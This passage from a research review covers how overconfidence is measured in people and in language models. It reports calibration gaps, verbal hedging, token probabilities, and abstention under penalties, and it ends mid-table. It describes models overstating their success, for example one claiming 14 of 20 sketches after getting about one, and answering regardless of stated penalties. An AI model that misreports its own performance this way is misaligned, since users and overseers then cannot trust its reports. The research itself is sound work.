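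Their figures for overestimation are low partly because sports results depend heavily on luck. In the football study, people's estimates of their own scores correlated 0.46 over the week, but their actual scores correlated only 0.14. Subtracting scores that are unrelated to anything else from both sets of estimates would lower the 0.46 correlation to about 0.26, close to the 0.29 Li and colleagues found for overestimation. Most of the instability therefore came from the football results, not from changes in how people judged themselves. The questionnaires also had the advantage of containing many items.

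Li and colleagues reply that subtracting accuracy is necessary because overconfidence is a comparison with the truth. They are right about the definition, but accuracy in a single week depends partly on luck. If a fan has a 55% chance of predicting each game correctly, she should expect to get 5.5 out of 10 right, and her estimate is no more overconfident in a week when she gets only 3. A better score would subtract her expected performance, which a researcher could estimate from many more predictions. Using fans' own estimates alone is misleading unless fans hardly differ in skill.

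### Why overprecision looked so consistent

The correlations for overprecision seem to show that at least one form of overconfidence is a trait. The score behind them does not compare each person with her own performance, however. It is

$$\text{overprecision} = \text{actual variance of all scores} - \text{variance of the stated distribution}$$

where variance measures how widely the scores are spread. The first term is the same for every participant in a given task, so it can't affect any correlation between people. Only the second term differs, and it depends entirely on how a person sets the sliders.

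Suppose one person gives all eleven possible scores the same percentage on every task, so the variance of her distribution is always 10. A second person always puts half of the participants on a score of 5 and a quarter each on 4 and 6, which gives a variance of 0.5. The actual variance was about 2.4 for both the baseball forecasts and the guessed weights, so the first person's overprecision would be about −7.6 on both tasks, and the second person's about +1.9. Their scores would be consistent across the two tasks even if neither person had thought about them.

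A habit of filling in sliders broadly or narrowly could therefore explain much of the 0.68. The sliders were also about other participants' scores, so filling them in narrowly did not mean that a person was sure of her own answers. On average, the stated distributions were wider than the true ones on all three tasks, so participants were underconfident by this measure. The same caution applies to the high reliability that Moore and Healy found for overprecision.

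### Different ways of asking how sure people are

If people's certainty is a stable quantity, different ways of asking about it should give similar answers. Li and colleagues tested this with the 242 people who had estimated their scores on the blurred images out of 10. Each of them then expressed how certain she was about that estimate in four ways:

- She rated, from 1 to 7, how confident she was that her score was within one point of her estimate.
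- She bet any part of a $1 bonus on the same thing, doubling her stake if she was right and losing it if she was wrong.
- She gave a range that she was 90% sure contained her score.
- She gave a probability for every possible score from 0 to 10, and the researchers added up the probabilities of the likeliest score and its two neighbours.

The six correlations between these measures averaged 0.11. To see what correlations coherent beliefs would produce, Li and colleagues simulated respondents who each answered all four questions from a single bell curve of beliefs about their own score, with its own centre and width. Each respondent used her curve to calculate her probability $p$ of being within one point. Her rating was $1 + 6p$, and she bet the whole dollar if $p$ was above 0.5 and nothing otherwise. Even after Li and colleagues added random error to each answer, with the same standard deviation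 as the real answers to that question, the correlations averaged 0.46. A group of 27 conference attendees, most of them academics, also predicted higher correlations than the real ones.

Li and colleagues infer that people improvise an answer to each such question rather than consult a clear inner sense of probability, and that small changes in wording affect the answers. The bets partly support this. A simulated respondent bets all or nothing, but only 96 of the 242 real participants did so. Risk aversion could also explain their partial bets, and it would weaken the agreement between bets and the other measures even in people with perfectly clear beliefs.

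The figure of 0.46 also depends on how much the simulated respondents differ. The widths of their curves varied from almost zero to 10 points, so some were nearly certain of their scores and others had almost no idea. Real people who had just looked at the same ten illegible pictures may all have been about equally unsure. If so, even clear and honest answers to the four questions would correlate weakly, because people would differ little in what the questions measure.

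Agreement between the measures was better on a more familiar topic. Li and colleagues asked 163 basketball fans to predict the winner and winning margin of the first game of the 2023 NBA Finals, and to say how certain they were that their margin was within five points of the true one. The same six correlations averaged 0.20. The ratings, the bets and a new percentage question correlated consistently with one another. The 90% ranges correlated less well, at 0.14 with the probabilities people gave for different margins and −0.03 with their bets. People may have more settled beliefs about a game they follow, or they may find it easier to say how sure they are than to express it as a range.

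Results for personality also changed with the method. In the baseball and football studies, people who scored higher on open-minded thinking tended to give narrower distributions for other people's scores, which would make them look more certain. In the image and basketball studies, they gave wider 90% ranges, a sign of less certainty. Two studies that each used only one of these methods could therefore report plausible but contradictory links with open-mindedness.

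These comparisons concern how certain people are of their estimates, which is different from how well they think they did. A person can be sure she got exactly 5 images right without claiming any skill. Two methods agree better when both measure how well people think they did. In the study by Binnendyk and Pennycook, people's average confidence in single answers correlated 0.52 with their estimated total above chance.

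Lawson and colleagues also devised the three-item Overconfidence Test, which measures confidence without requiring people to perform a task, so luck cannot distort the score. One item asks how likely the respondent is to win if 100 people guess the number of jellybeans in a jar and the ten closest guesses win a prize. The average answer in a large group should be 10%, since only ten people can win, although someone who is good at such guesses could justify a higher figure.

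This test correlated 0.42 with the estimate on the blurred images. Its internal consistency in that study was 0.59, and the estimate's retest correlation was 0.53, so the highest correlation we could expect is about 0.56. The agreement is therefore quite close for two short measures. However, both measures ask people for a number they have little evidence for, so a habit of giving high numbers would affect both. In the football study, the same test correlated 0.21 with overestimation in the first week but only 0.03 in the second.

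### The two sides test the question together

Researchers on both sides of the dispute later ran a joint study, *Is Overconfidence a Trait?*, whose authors include Binnendyk, Pennycook, Li, Hale and Moore. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents agree in advance on a test that both consider fair. The two teams registered their predictions and analyses before collecting data from 942 American adults, so neither side could choose the most favourable analysis after seeing the results.

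Researchers developed several new tasks on which performance was ostensibly random. This improves on the blurred images, where the average of 5.9 may have reflected some real perception. If nobody can do better than chance, the correct level of confidence is known in advance and is the same for everyone. People's actual scores can then correlate across tasks only by chance, so general ability can't produce the false common core described above.

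People who were more confident on one of these tasks were also more confident on the others. The relationships were robust in both the raw correlations and confirmatory factor analysis, which tests whether data fit a pattern specified beforehand, such as one common source for all the scores. The two teams concluded that overconfidence "might be a trait".

This result is hard to explain if consistent confidence is only a by-product of consistent skill. Some people expect to perform relatively well on a range of tasks that give them little reason to. This is also stronger evidence of overconfidence than the blurred images alone, as long as participants had no good reason to think that skill would help them. But someone who believes she is taking a real test may reasonably expect to do a little better than chance.

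Overconfidence might be a trait, but this remains uncertain, mainly because the study varied the tasks more than the way it asked about confidence. Li and colleagues regard this as a weakness of their study. The relatively high correlations they found were between the percentages people gave for their confidence in single answers. Someone who tends to choose high percentages would do so on every task, just as someone who sets narrow ranges on sliders does so whether the subject is baseball or body weight. The correlations can't distinguish this habit from a real belief in one's abilities.

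The bets described earlier, which offer the same prize for either choice, could help to show whether people who report high confidence on random tasks mean it. If they also prefer to bet on their own answers on those tasks, they probably do. A researcher could then give them tests that depend on skill. If they have a general disposition to overconfidence, they should overestimate their scores more than equally able people do, and should still do so months later.

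## What language models say about their confidence when difficulty varies

In a preregistered study, Michael and colleagues found the same hard-easy effect in language models as in people. They tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025 that developers have since replaced, so the results for individual models are out of date. The study is still useful for understanding the overconfidence score because it reports each model's confidence and accuracy on every test.

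### Eleven models on six tests

Four of the tests are ordinary question sets: true-or-false statements in BoolQ, multiple-choice science questions in SciQ, reading questions from an American university admission test in SAT-EN, and logic puzzles from the law school admission test in LSAT-AR. In HaluEval, the researchers give the model a question with an answer they prepared, tell it that the answer is its own, and ask only for the probability that the answer is correct. The sixth test, LifeEval, has questions about how long people will live.

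The prompts asked for brief reasoning, then an answer and a confidence between 0 and 1, except on HaluEval. Models had to give a probability for every option, adding up to 1, on SciQ, SAT-EN and LSAT-AR, and a single number on the other tests. Michael and colleagues dropped 54 replies in which a model hedged with words such as "maybe", and kept only the questions that every model had answered. Removing hedged replies could make models look more confident than they were, but 54 is too few to matter much when LifeEval alone produced 8,261 replies.

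Overall, the models were 88% confident and 79% accurate, so they were overconfident by 9 points. The following results for each test are averages of the paper's separate figures for the eleven models, and gaps are rounded after subtraction.

| Test | Accuracy (%) | Confidence (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 52.1 | 68.9 | +16.8 |
| LifeEval | 53.4 | 60.6 | +7.2 |
| LSAT-AR | 58.6 | 84.0 | +25.5 |
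| BoolQ | 82.0 | 92.4 | +10.5 |
| SAT-EN | 94.4 | 82.0 | −12.4 |
| SciQ | 96.2 | 91.0 | −5.2 |

On average, models were underconfident on the two easiest tests and overconfident on the other four. Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model, was the only exception on the two easiest tests, where it was slightly overconfident. The other four tests had more exceptions. For instance, OpenAI's o3 was underconfident by 3 points on BoolQ and by 15 on LSAT-AR.

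Difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because models were more overconfident on BoolQ than on LifeEval even though they scored much higher on BoolQ. The form of the question may also matter. Both tests that produced underconfidence asked for a probability for every option, which can lead a model to assign some probability to the wrong ones, whereas BoolQ asked for a single number. Comparing different tests therefore doesn't isolate the effect of difficulty.

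### Making the same question harder

LifeEval varies the difficulty of its questions without changing their form. In a typical question, the model guesses how old an American man who has lived to at least 25 will be when he dies, and states how certain it is that the guess is within five years of the truth. The wider this margin, the easier the question. The test's 751 questions vary the person's sex, the age already reached and the margin.

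Michael and colleagues scored each guess with official American life tables. If $g$ is the model's guess, $R$ the margin, $a$ the age already reached and $T$ the age at death, the score is

$$P(\,g - R \le T \le g + R \;\mid\; T \ge a\,)$$

Suppose that 25% of men who reach 25 die between the ages of 73 and 83. A guess of 78 with a five-year margin then scores 25%, and a model that was 35% sure of this guess was overconfident by 10 points. The score is the guess's actual chance of being right, so it isn't affected by the luck that distorted the sports fans' results in the previous section.

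At the narrowest margin, models were 34.2% confident on average, but their guesses had only a 9.6% chance of being right. At a margin of 20 years, they were 80.5% confident, and their guesses had a 92.0% chance of being right. The chance of being right rose by 82 percentage points, while confidence rose by only 46, or about 0.56 points for each point of the other. On a straight line between these two results, confidence would equal the chance of being right at about 66%. Models would look overconfident on questions harder than that and underconfident on easier ones.

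A model that reports 90% confidence in every answer is an extreme case of not adjusting confidence to difficulty. It is overconfident by 40 percentage points on a test where it gets half the answers right, and underconfident by 7 on a test where it gets 97% right. It is overconfident about the hard questions, but because it behaves the same way on both tests, the difference between the two scores reflects only the choice of questions. The models in the study did adjust their confidence to difficulty, but, like people, too little.

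The five models that the study classed as reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, adjusted much better than the other six. On LifeEval, their confidence correlated 0.94 on average with their chance of being right, compared with 0.48 for the others. Some of this advantage could come from memory, because the life tables are public. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro showed strong signs of using specific figures from the tables in 71% of their replies. When Michael and colleagues removed every reply with such signs, the hard-easy effect remained. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4 still had hundreds of replies left, and their confidence stayed within 2 percentage points of their chance of being right on average.

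Models may fail to adjust because they can't tell which questions are hard for them. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) had models rate the difficulty of graduate economics exam tasks from 1 to 10 without solving them. The models recognised the hardest tasks, but among the rest their ratings barely tracked how often they succeeded. Their confidence also depends on how they are prompted. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) found that asking for confidence first and the answer in a separate prompt significantly reduced overconfidence and made confidence vary with difficulty in a more human-like way.

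### Whether the ranking is only a ranking by accuracy

The difference score tends to rank people by how little they know, and it could do the same with models. Michael and colleagues' tables can be used to check this. The first three columns below show each model's results averaged over the six tests, weighted equally. The last two show each model's gap on HaluEval and LifeEval.

| Model | Accuracy | Confidence | Gap | HaluEval gap | LifeEval gap |
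|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.1 | 81.0 | +17.9 | +19.1 | +11.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 68.3 | 82.7 | +14.4 | +11.6 | +18.5 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 65.8 | 79.6 | +13.8 | +36.5 | +26.7 |
| GPT-4o | 69.7 | 81.1 | +11.4 | +24.4 | +5.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 71.9 | 80.5 | +8.6 | +43.6 | −4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 71.1 | 77.7 | +6.6 | +7.8 | −1.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 69.2 | 74.5 | +5.3 | +15.0 | +10.5 |
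| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.4 | 83.8 | +3.4 | +8.2 | +9.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.7 | 82.4 | +2.6 | +9.0 | +2.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.6 | 83.2 | +2.5 | +8.0 | −0.4 |
| o3 | 80.8 | 71.7 | −9.1 | +1.7 | −0.1 |

The overall ranking is mostly a ranking by accuracy. In these averages, overconfidence correlates −0.86 with accuracy but only +0.49 with confidence, and confidence and accuracy are practically unrelated (0.02). Without o3, which was unusually cautious, the correlation with confidence falls to −0.04, while the one with accuracy is −0.89.

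Much of this comes from LSAT-AR. Four models solved more than 95% of its puzzles, and the other seven solved fewer than half. Those seven were all overconfident by at least 26 points, while the four strong models ranged from 15 points underconfident to 4 points overconfident. The published percentages imply that the test had 86 questions. If a researcher dropped this short test, overconfidence would correlate −0.71 with accuracy and +0.86 with confidence, which would largely reverse the answer.

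HaluEval and LifeEval are better for comparing models because accuracy hardly varies between models on either test. On HaluEval it is the same for every model because the researchers prepared the answers, 52.1% of which were correct. A model that recognised every correct answer would be about 52% confident on average, as would one that always said "52%". On LifeEval, every model except Llama 3.1 8B had an average chance of success between 53% and 55%. The large differences in overconfidence on these two tests therefore come almost entirely from the models' stated confidence. On HaluEval, o3 was overconfident by 2 percentage points and Claude Sonnet 4 by 44.

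More able models may be less overconfident, and not only because the measure subtracts accuracy from confidence. Overconfidence on HaluEval has a correlation of about −0.55 with accuracy on the other tests, but with only eleven models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.87 to +0.07. A model's rank on one test may also be a poor guide to its rank on another. Claude Sonnet 4 was the most overconfident model on HaluEval and the most underconfident on LifeEval.

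### Confidence in words

Chatbot users mostly see confidence expressed in words such as "probably", which give researchers no number to compare with accuracy. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) instead measures overconfidence as the share of strongly worded answers that are wrong.

Rathi and colleagues gave GPT-4o and two versions of Llama 3.1 the same 7,494 multiple-choice questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. Model answers seldom include expressions of certainty or doubt unless prompted, so each prompt contained ten sample answers, five worded confidently and five uncertainly. Three raters per language sorted GPT-4o's expressions into weak ("I think"), moderate ("It is most likely") and strong ("I am 100% sure it is"). Classifiers trained on these ratings then sorted the Llama models' expressions.

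| Model | Strongly worded answers that were wrong | All answers that were wrong (average over languages) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% | 22% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 39% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49% | 61% |

The second column is calculated from the models' accuracy in each language. The columns aren't exactly comparable, because the first leaves out replies with no expression of confidence, but they rank the models in the same order. This score is also confounded by ability. If two models put "I'm certain" in front of every answer, the less accurate one will have more errors among its strongly worded answers.

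A model's wording is informative only if its strongly worded answers are right more often than its weakly worded ones. GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were slightly more accurate. Neither Llama model showed a significant difference, so their users would have learned little from how sure an answer sounded.

The score also ignores how often a model uses strong wording. In English, 42% of GPT-4o's answers were strongly worded and 11% of those were wrong, so confident errors made up about 5% of all its answers. In Mandarin, the figures were 80% and 18%, so confident errors made up about 14%. Comparisons across languages partly measure convention, so this threefold difference doesn't necessarily mean that GPT-4o was more confident in Mandarin. Mandarin speakers and German speakers also tend to use strong expressions, while Japanese speakers hedge more, and 59% of GPT-4o's expressions in Japanese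 were weak. The raters often disagreed. On a scale where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored from 0.26 for Mandarin to 0.45 for English.

Researchers could instead translate words into probabilities and calculate overconfidence as usual, but the translation is uncertain. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) cites studies in which people used and understood "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%. According to *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), people's readings of "possible" tend to cluster near zero and near 50%. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* that models attach substantially different probabilities to such words than people do. Researchers should use the readers' meanings to test whether a model misleads its readers, and measure its accuracy when it uses each expression to test whether it separates its good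 answers from its bad ones.

### How far words, numbers and token probabilities agree

A model that seems cautious in words can seem overconfident when it rates its confidence with a number. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026), Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi gave a small model, Qwen3-4B, short stories about hidden objects. In one, a stamp is in a yellow, a white or a black case, and it is not in the black one, so it could be in either of the other two. The model had to complete a sentence about where the stamp was, answer a question with the option of saying "I don't know", or rate its confidence from 1 to 5. On 300 such stories, it expressed false certainty in 14% of its sentences, 27% of its answers and 80% of its ratings, counting only a rating of 5 as certain.

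The high figure for ratings may be partly due to the prompt, which asked the model to rate its confidence in "the answer" although it hadn't given one. A 5 could therefore have meant that the model was certain the story left the matter open. A second experiment suggests that the difference has another cause, though it doesn't rule out a misunderstanding of the scale. Mazzaccara and colleagues found 20 components of the model's internal activity that pushed it towards words such as "might". Strengthening these components on the stories the model had got wrong corrected 32 of 34 sentences and 30 of 82 answers, but only one of 241 ratings. At least in this model, whatever produces verbal hedging hardly affects its confidence ratings. The researchers note that larger models, and models that reason before answering, tend to be less overconfident.

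Wording also did best in a much larger study, *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025), in which Tao, Dong and colleagues tested 80 models on difficult multiple-choice questions. They recorded the confidence each model stated as a number and its token probabilities, and used another language model to judge how uncertain the wording of its response was. The judged wording had lower calibration errors than the other two measures and separated right answers from wrong ones better.

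Part of that success has little to do with confidence. Small models often ignored the instructions or gave no sign of uncertainty. The judge tended to rate these responses as uncertain, and many of them were wrong, so a garbled response could count as well-calibrated uncertainty. More accurate models weren't always better calibrated. GPT-4.1 was accurate but poorly calibrated, and a large Qwen3 model was better calibrated despite being less accurate.

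Tao and colleagues also compared Qwen3 models before and after post-training, and found that calibration errors were lower afterwards by all three measures. Michael and colleagues suggest that post-training could make models overconfident, because users may prefer assured answers. The lower errors are only indirect evidence about overconfidence, because a calibration error doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident.

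Token probabilities look more objective than a model's statements, but they depend heavily on the text that comes before the answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, showed this by holding the answers fixed. They asked five openly available models, including Qwen3.5-9B from 2026, for a short answer and the probability that it was correct. They then calculated how probable that same answer was in different contexts. Their score is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's tokens. For an answer of three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.6, it is

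$$(0.9 \times 0.5 \times 0.6)^{1/3} \approx 0.65$$

After the bare question, the answers' average score was 0.149, below accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and test. After the prompt that had asked for an answer and a probability, the same answers' average score was 0.732, above accuracy in all 20. The same models and answers would therefore count as underconfident in the first case and overconfident in the second. Much of the difference arises when the prompt asks for only a short guess, without mentioning confidence. A chat model will probably begin its reply to a bare question with a full sentence, so a one-word answer is an unlikely continuation even when the sentence would contain that answer.

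The context also changes how the token score compares with the stated number. In the table, the ranking score is the probability that a correct answer scores higher than a wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than random guessing.

| Measure of confidence in the same answers | Calibration error | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|
| Stated number | 0.433 | 0.702 |
| Token probability after the bare question | 0.309 | 0.568 |
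| Token probability after the confidence prompt | 0.308 | 0.757 |

The stated number ranks answers better than the token score in the first context and worse in the second. The token score has the lower average calibration error in both contexts, but in 8 of the 20 combinations the context changed which measure was better calibrated. Kim and Kang also gave the models answers to rate, and found that stated confidence barely distinguished correct answers from plausible wrong ones.

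Michael and colleagues found that stated confidence and token probability had similar calibration errors for GPT-4o and the two Llama models, though stated confidence was usually slightly better calibrated. Token probabilities tended to be higher than stated confidence, and the reasoning the models wrote before each answer had inflated them. Fewer than 1% of token probabilities were multiples of 5%, compared with 91% of the confidence figures given by models not classed as reasoning models.

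These studies disagree about which method is best, and most compare how well the methods perform, not whether they give low confidence to the same answers. Two methods could have the same calibration error but give low confidence to answers to entirely different questions. We therefore can't treat words, numbers and token probabilities as interchangeable measures of overconfidence, and anyone who claims that a model is overconfident needs to specify which of them they used.

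### People and models on the same tasks

A test given only to models can't show whether they are more overconfident than people would be. In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025) gave people and chatbots the same five tasks. The chatbots were the free versions available between late 2023 and early 2025, so these results also describe older systems.

The first two tasks were to predict the results of American football games and the Oscar winners. People got 60.6% of the games right and estimated 58.7%. ChatGPT got 66.4% right and estimated 67.1%, while Google's Bard got 56.7% right and estimated 65.7%. For the Oscars, people and ChatGPT both overestimated their scores by an average of 0.6 winners out of nine, and Gemini's average estimate matched its average score.

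In the other three tasks, respondents identified 20 rough sketches, answered 22 trivia questions with "more" or "fewer", and answered 30 two-choice questions about an unnamed university. They predicted their scores after a short practice round with feedback, then estimated them again after the task without seeing the correct answers. Each cell below gives the average score, then the estimates before and after the task.

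| Respondents | Sketches (20) | Trivia (22) | University (30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.4; 13.1; 12.9 | 11.5; 11.2; 9.7 | 15.5; 18.0; 16.7 |
| ChatGPT | 12.5; 13.2; 16.1 | 13.8; 17.1; 17.2 | 16.3; 22.7; 22.9 |
| Gemini | 0.9; 10.0; 14.4 | 9.8; 14.8; 16.5 | 16.7; 17.8; 20.2 |
| Claude Sonnet | not tested | 16.2; 14.1; 15.1 | 19.3; 18.9; 20.3 |
| Claude Haiku | not tested | 13.2; 14.8; 13.7 | 14.1; 18.0; 17.5 |

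Gemini identified about one of the 20 sketches, but afterwards estimated that it had identified 14. People's estimates fell after every task. On the trivia questions they fell too far, to below the score of 11 expected from guessing. ChatGPT's and Gemini's estimates rose after all three tasks, and Gemini's became less accurate each time. Claude Haiku was the only model whose estimates became more accurate on both of the tasks it took.

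Cash and colleagues suggest that people use their experience of the task, such as the feeling of struggling to recall something, and that chatbots lack such cues. The results fit this explanation but don't establish it, since Haiku improved even though it probably had no such feelings. The results also show that the timing of the question matters. Before the sketch task, ChatGPT and people were both overconfident by 0.7 points. Afterwards, ChatGPT was overconfident by 3.6 points and people by 0.5. A researcher who asked only beforehand would have concluded that ChatGPT and people were equally overconfident.

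In this study, each chatbot repeated the last two tasks 100 times, and the analysis treated each conversation as a separate person, although one model's answers vary much less than those of different people. After the trivia questions, for instance, ChatGPT's estimates had a standard deviation of 0.7, compared with 3.8 for people. The statistical tests can therefore show that a particular version of ChatGPT overestimated its score on these questions, but not how chatbots in general compare with people.

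Confidence in single answers was no more consistent. On the sketches, the ranking score was between 0.74 and 0.79 for people and both chatbots. On the trivia questions, it was 0.50 for people, 0.48 for Haiku and 0.65 for Sonnet. A score of 0.50 is chance, so people were generally no more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones. On the university questions, the score was not much above chance for people or either chatbot.

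Cash and colleagues also asked whether people and models were overconfident about the same items. On the sketches, average overconfidence for each word correlated 0.91 between people and ChatGPT, which they take as a sign of some similarity in how the two judge their own performance. But accuracy on the sketches also correlated 0.87, and that alone could make their overconfidence correlate. On the trivia questions, the same items were not hard for both people and models, and their overconfidence was not significantly correlated either.

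## What language models do: attempting, abstaining, betting and stopping

A language model can state that it is 60% sure of an answer and still give that answer when being wrong would do far more harm than being right would do good. Its stated confidence may be accurate, but anyone who relies on its decision can expect to be worse off. Researchers therefore also study what models do when they can decline a question, hand it to a teammate, bet on it or stop working on it. A model's choices, like a person's, can reflect its attitude to risk as well as its confidence, but they can also reflect habits from training.

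### When an attempt is worth making

Suppose a right answer earns $g$ points, a wrong one costs $l$ points, and abstention (declining to answer) earns nothing. If a model has a probability $p$ of being right, an attempt earns $pg - (1-p)l$ points on average. This is above zero only when

$$p > \frac{l}{g + l}$$

The right-hand side is the attempt threshold. With $g = 1$, the threshold is 50% if a wrong answer loses one point and 80% if it loses four. A model that answers every question at $l = 4$ and gets 60% right averages 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 4 = −1.0 points per question, so it would score higher by answering nothing.

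Such a model might be overconfident, for example 90% confident in answers that are right 60% of the time. It might ignore the penalty and answer whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. Or training might have given it a habit of answering, however unsure it is. Testing the model with several different penalties can separate these explanations, but one penalty isn't enough. The table shows how many of the same 100 questions four imaginary models would attempt. Each model's real chance of being right is 95% on 40 questions, 70% on 30 and 45% on the other 30. The overconfident model estimates these chances at 99%, 85% and 60%.

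| Model | $l = 1$ (threshold 50%) | $l = 4$ (80%) | $l = 9$ (90%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well calibrated, applies the threshold | 70 | 40 | 40 |
| Overconfident, applies the threshold | 100 | 70 | 40 |
| Well calibrated, ignores the penalty | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Always answers | 100 | 100 | 100 |

At the lowest penalty, the overconfident model behaves like the one that always answers. As the penalty rises, it starts to decline questions, though fewer than it should at $l = 4$. The last two models behave the same way at every penalty. But a model that was 99% sure of everything would also attempt all 100 questions at every penalty shown, so researchers need a separate measure of its confidence. They also can't treat a high attempt rate as overconfidence, because a model that knows more should attempt more questions.

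The habit of answering is a plausible explanation because many tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a mistake or an abstention. A guess then never scores worse than abstaining, so the confidence threshold for answering is zero. Training rewards can also build in a threshold. *TIAR* (2026) points out that a reward of +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining sets it at 50%. A model trained this way might keep answering at 60% confidence even when a user tells it that each mistake loses four points.

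### Contracts to write code

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, offered GPT, Claude and Llama models a series of nine contracts, each for a short programming task in Python. For each contract, the model estimated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it wrote the program and was told whether it had earned or lost a dollar. Each model went through 512 such series.

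To control for ability, Barkan and colleagues chose tasks that either all the models could solve (271 tasks) or none could (193), and mixed them so that every model had a 50% chance of success. They adjusted the tasks for two models released later. A model would make no profit on average by accepting every contract or by declining them all. One that predicted its successes perfectly would accept half the contracts and earn 50 cents per contract offered. Because all the models had the same success rate, differences in overconfidence could come only from their stated confidence.

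Every model still overestimated its chances of success on the ninth contract. GPT-4.1 barely changed its estimates, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 lowered its estimates somewhat and by the fifth contract was accepting only about half of them. Its profits rose because it declined the tasks it was less sure of, which it would have failed more often, but it had not become better at recognising which tasks it could solve.

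Stated confidence and decisions agreed closely. For each model, Barkan and colleagues looked for the level of stated confidence that best separated the contracts it accepted from those it declined, allowing this cutoff to vary with the model's profits so far. The cutoffs correctly predicted nearly all the decisions. Models also tended to be risk-averse, declining some contracts even though they gave themselves a better than even chance. For example, if a model with no profit so far accepts only above 70%, and we set the value of gaining a dollar at 1, the value $u$ of losing one must satisfy

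$$0.7 \times 1 + 0.3\,u = 0$$

so $u$ is about −2.3. The model acts as if losing a dollar matters 2.3 times as much as gaining one.

A cutoff of 70% doesn't necessarily indicate risk aversion, because a model that has just failed several contracts might act as if its stated 70% were closer to 50%. The prompt's instruction to take past failures on accepted contracts as a sign of overconfidence encouraged this. The close agreement between percentages and decisions may also be partly due to the format, because each model gave both in the same short reply, with the percentage first. After writing "30%", a model would naturally continue with "no". Since the penalty was always one dollar, this experiment can't show whether models respond to the size of the penalty.

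### Raising the penalty

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, 2026) gave ten models questions from three tests: school mathematics, graduate-level science, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. A right answer earned one point, and the penalty for a wrong one varied up to 100 points. Answering is worthwhile only above 91% confidence when the penalty is 10 points, and above 99% when it is 100. The models answered almost every question whatever the penalty. Their stated confidence didn't change with the penalty either, but this was appropriate because a penalty doesn't affect how likely an answer is to be right.

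To compare results across penalties, Wang and colleagues divided the average points per question by $1 + l$. With one point for a right answer, this score equals

$$\text{share attempted} \times (\text{accuracy on attempted questions} - \text{attempt threshold})$$

The model that is right 60% of the time and always answers at $l = 4$ scores 1 × (0.6 − 0.8) = −0.2, which is its −1.0 points divided by five. A model that always abstains scores zero.

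The table gives results for six of the models on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 points or more. The third column shows how often each model's decision to answer or abstain was right given its stated confidence. The last column shows the score the model would have had if all its decisions had been right by that standard.

| Model | Average stated confidence (%) | Decisions that fit it (%) | Score | Score if all decisions fit |
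|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89 | 40 | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| GPT-5 mini | 67 | 26 | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 Thinking | 76 | 12 | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| GPT-5 nano | 51 | 19 | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 94 | 49 | −0.790 | −0.369 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 91 | 15 | −0.853 | −0.169 |

All ten models scored below zero, so a program that never answered would have scored higher. On the graduate science questions, nine of the ten averaged above zero across all penalties, including low ones. Gemini 3 Flash, released in December 2025, scored highest at 0.366. These scores are the most recent in this comparison, but they don't cover models released in 2026. A more accurate model would score higher even if it never abstained, so the score measures ability as well as judgement.

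The last two columns help separate overconfidence from a failure to act on confidence. The difference between them is what a model lost by not following its own stated confidence. Any loss in the last column means the model's stated confidence was too high, since a well-calibrated model that applied the threshold would not lose points on average. GPT-5 nano lost points almost entirely because it didn't act on its stated confidence. Qwen3-Next Thinking would still have lost nearly half as many points if it had followed its stated confidence, because it was often extremely confident in wrong answers.

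The percentage of fitting decisions is harder to interpret. GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5 nano had similarly low percentages, but their mismatches differed greatly in size. With fitting decisions counted as zero, stated confidence was on the wrong side of the threshold by an average of 6 percentage points for GPT-4.1 mini and 37 for GPT-5 nano. GPT-4.1 mini was often only a little less confident than it needed to be. GPT-5 nano reported about 51% confidence on average but still answered when it needed more than 90%.

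The prompt told models to "provide your best answer", which may have encouraged answering. But the models hardly changed when Wang and colleagues added an instruction to use their confidence and abstain if it was too low. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) also found that leading models were effectively "penalty-blind" when a prompt stated the penalty. Training with penalties did change their behaviour, and models trained for one fixed penalty did better than a single model trained to handle several. These results suggest that training is a large part of the problem, because a model can learn to abstain without learning to adjust when the penalty for a mistake changes.

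### When one sentence changes the result

Some models abstain more as the threshold rises. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) describes an earlier case study by Kalai and colleagues in which four leading models did so. At thresholds of 75% and 90%, however, they still scored worse than a model that always abstained. The models may have responded to the threshold because the prompt stated it directly, so they didn't need to calculate it from a penalty.

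Moon used the same wording to test small, openly available models on short factual questions. The main group was 12 versions of four models, taken from different stages of post-training. Moon stated thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%, and in half the conditions added a line telling the model to reply only with its answer or "I abstain". The table shows the average percentage of questions on which the 12 versions abstained.

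| Prompt | No threshold | 50% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
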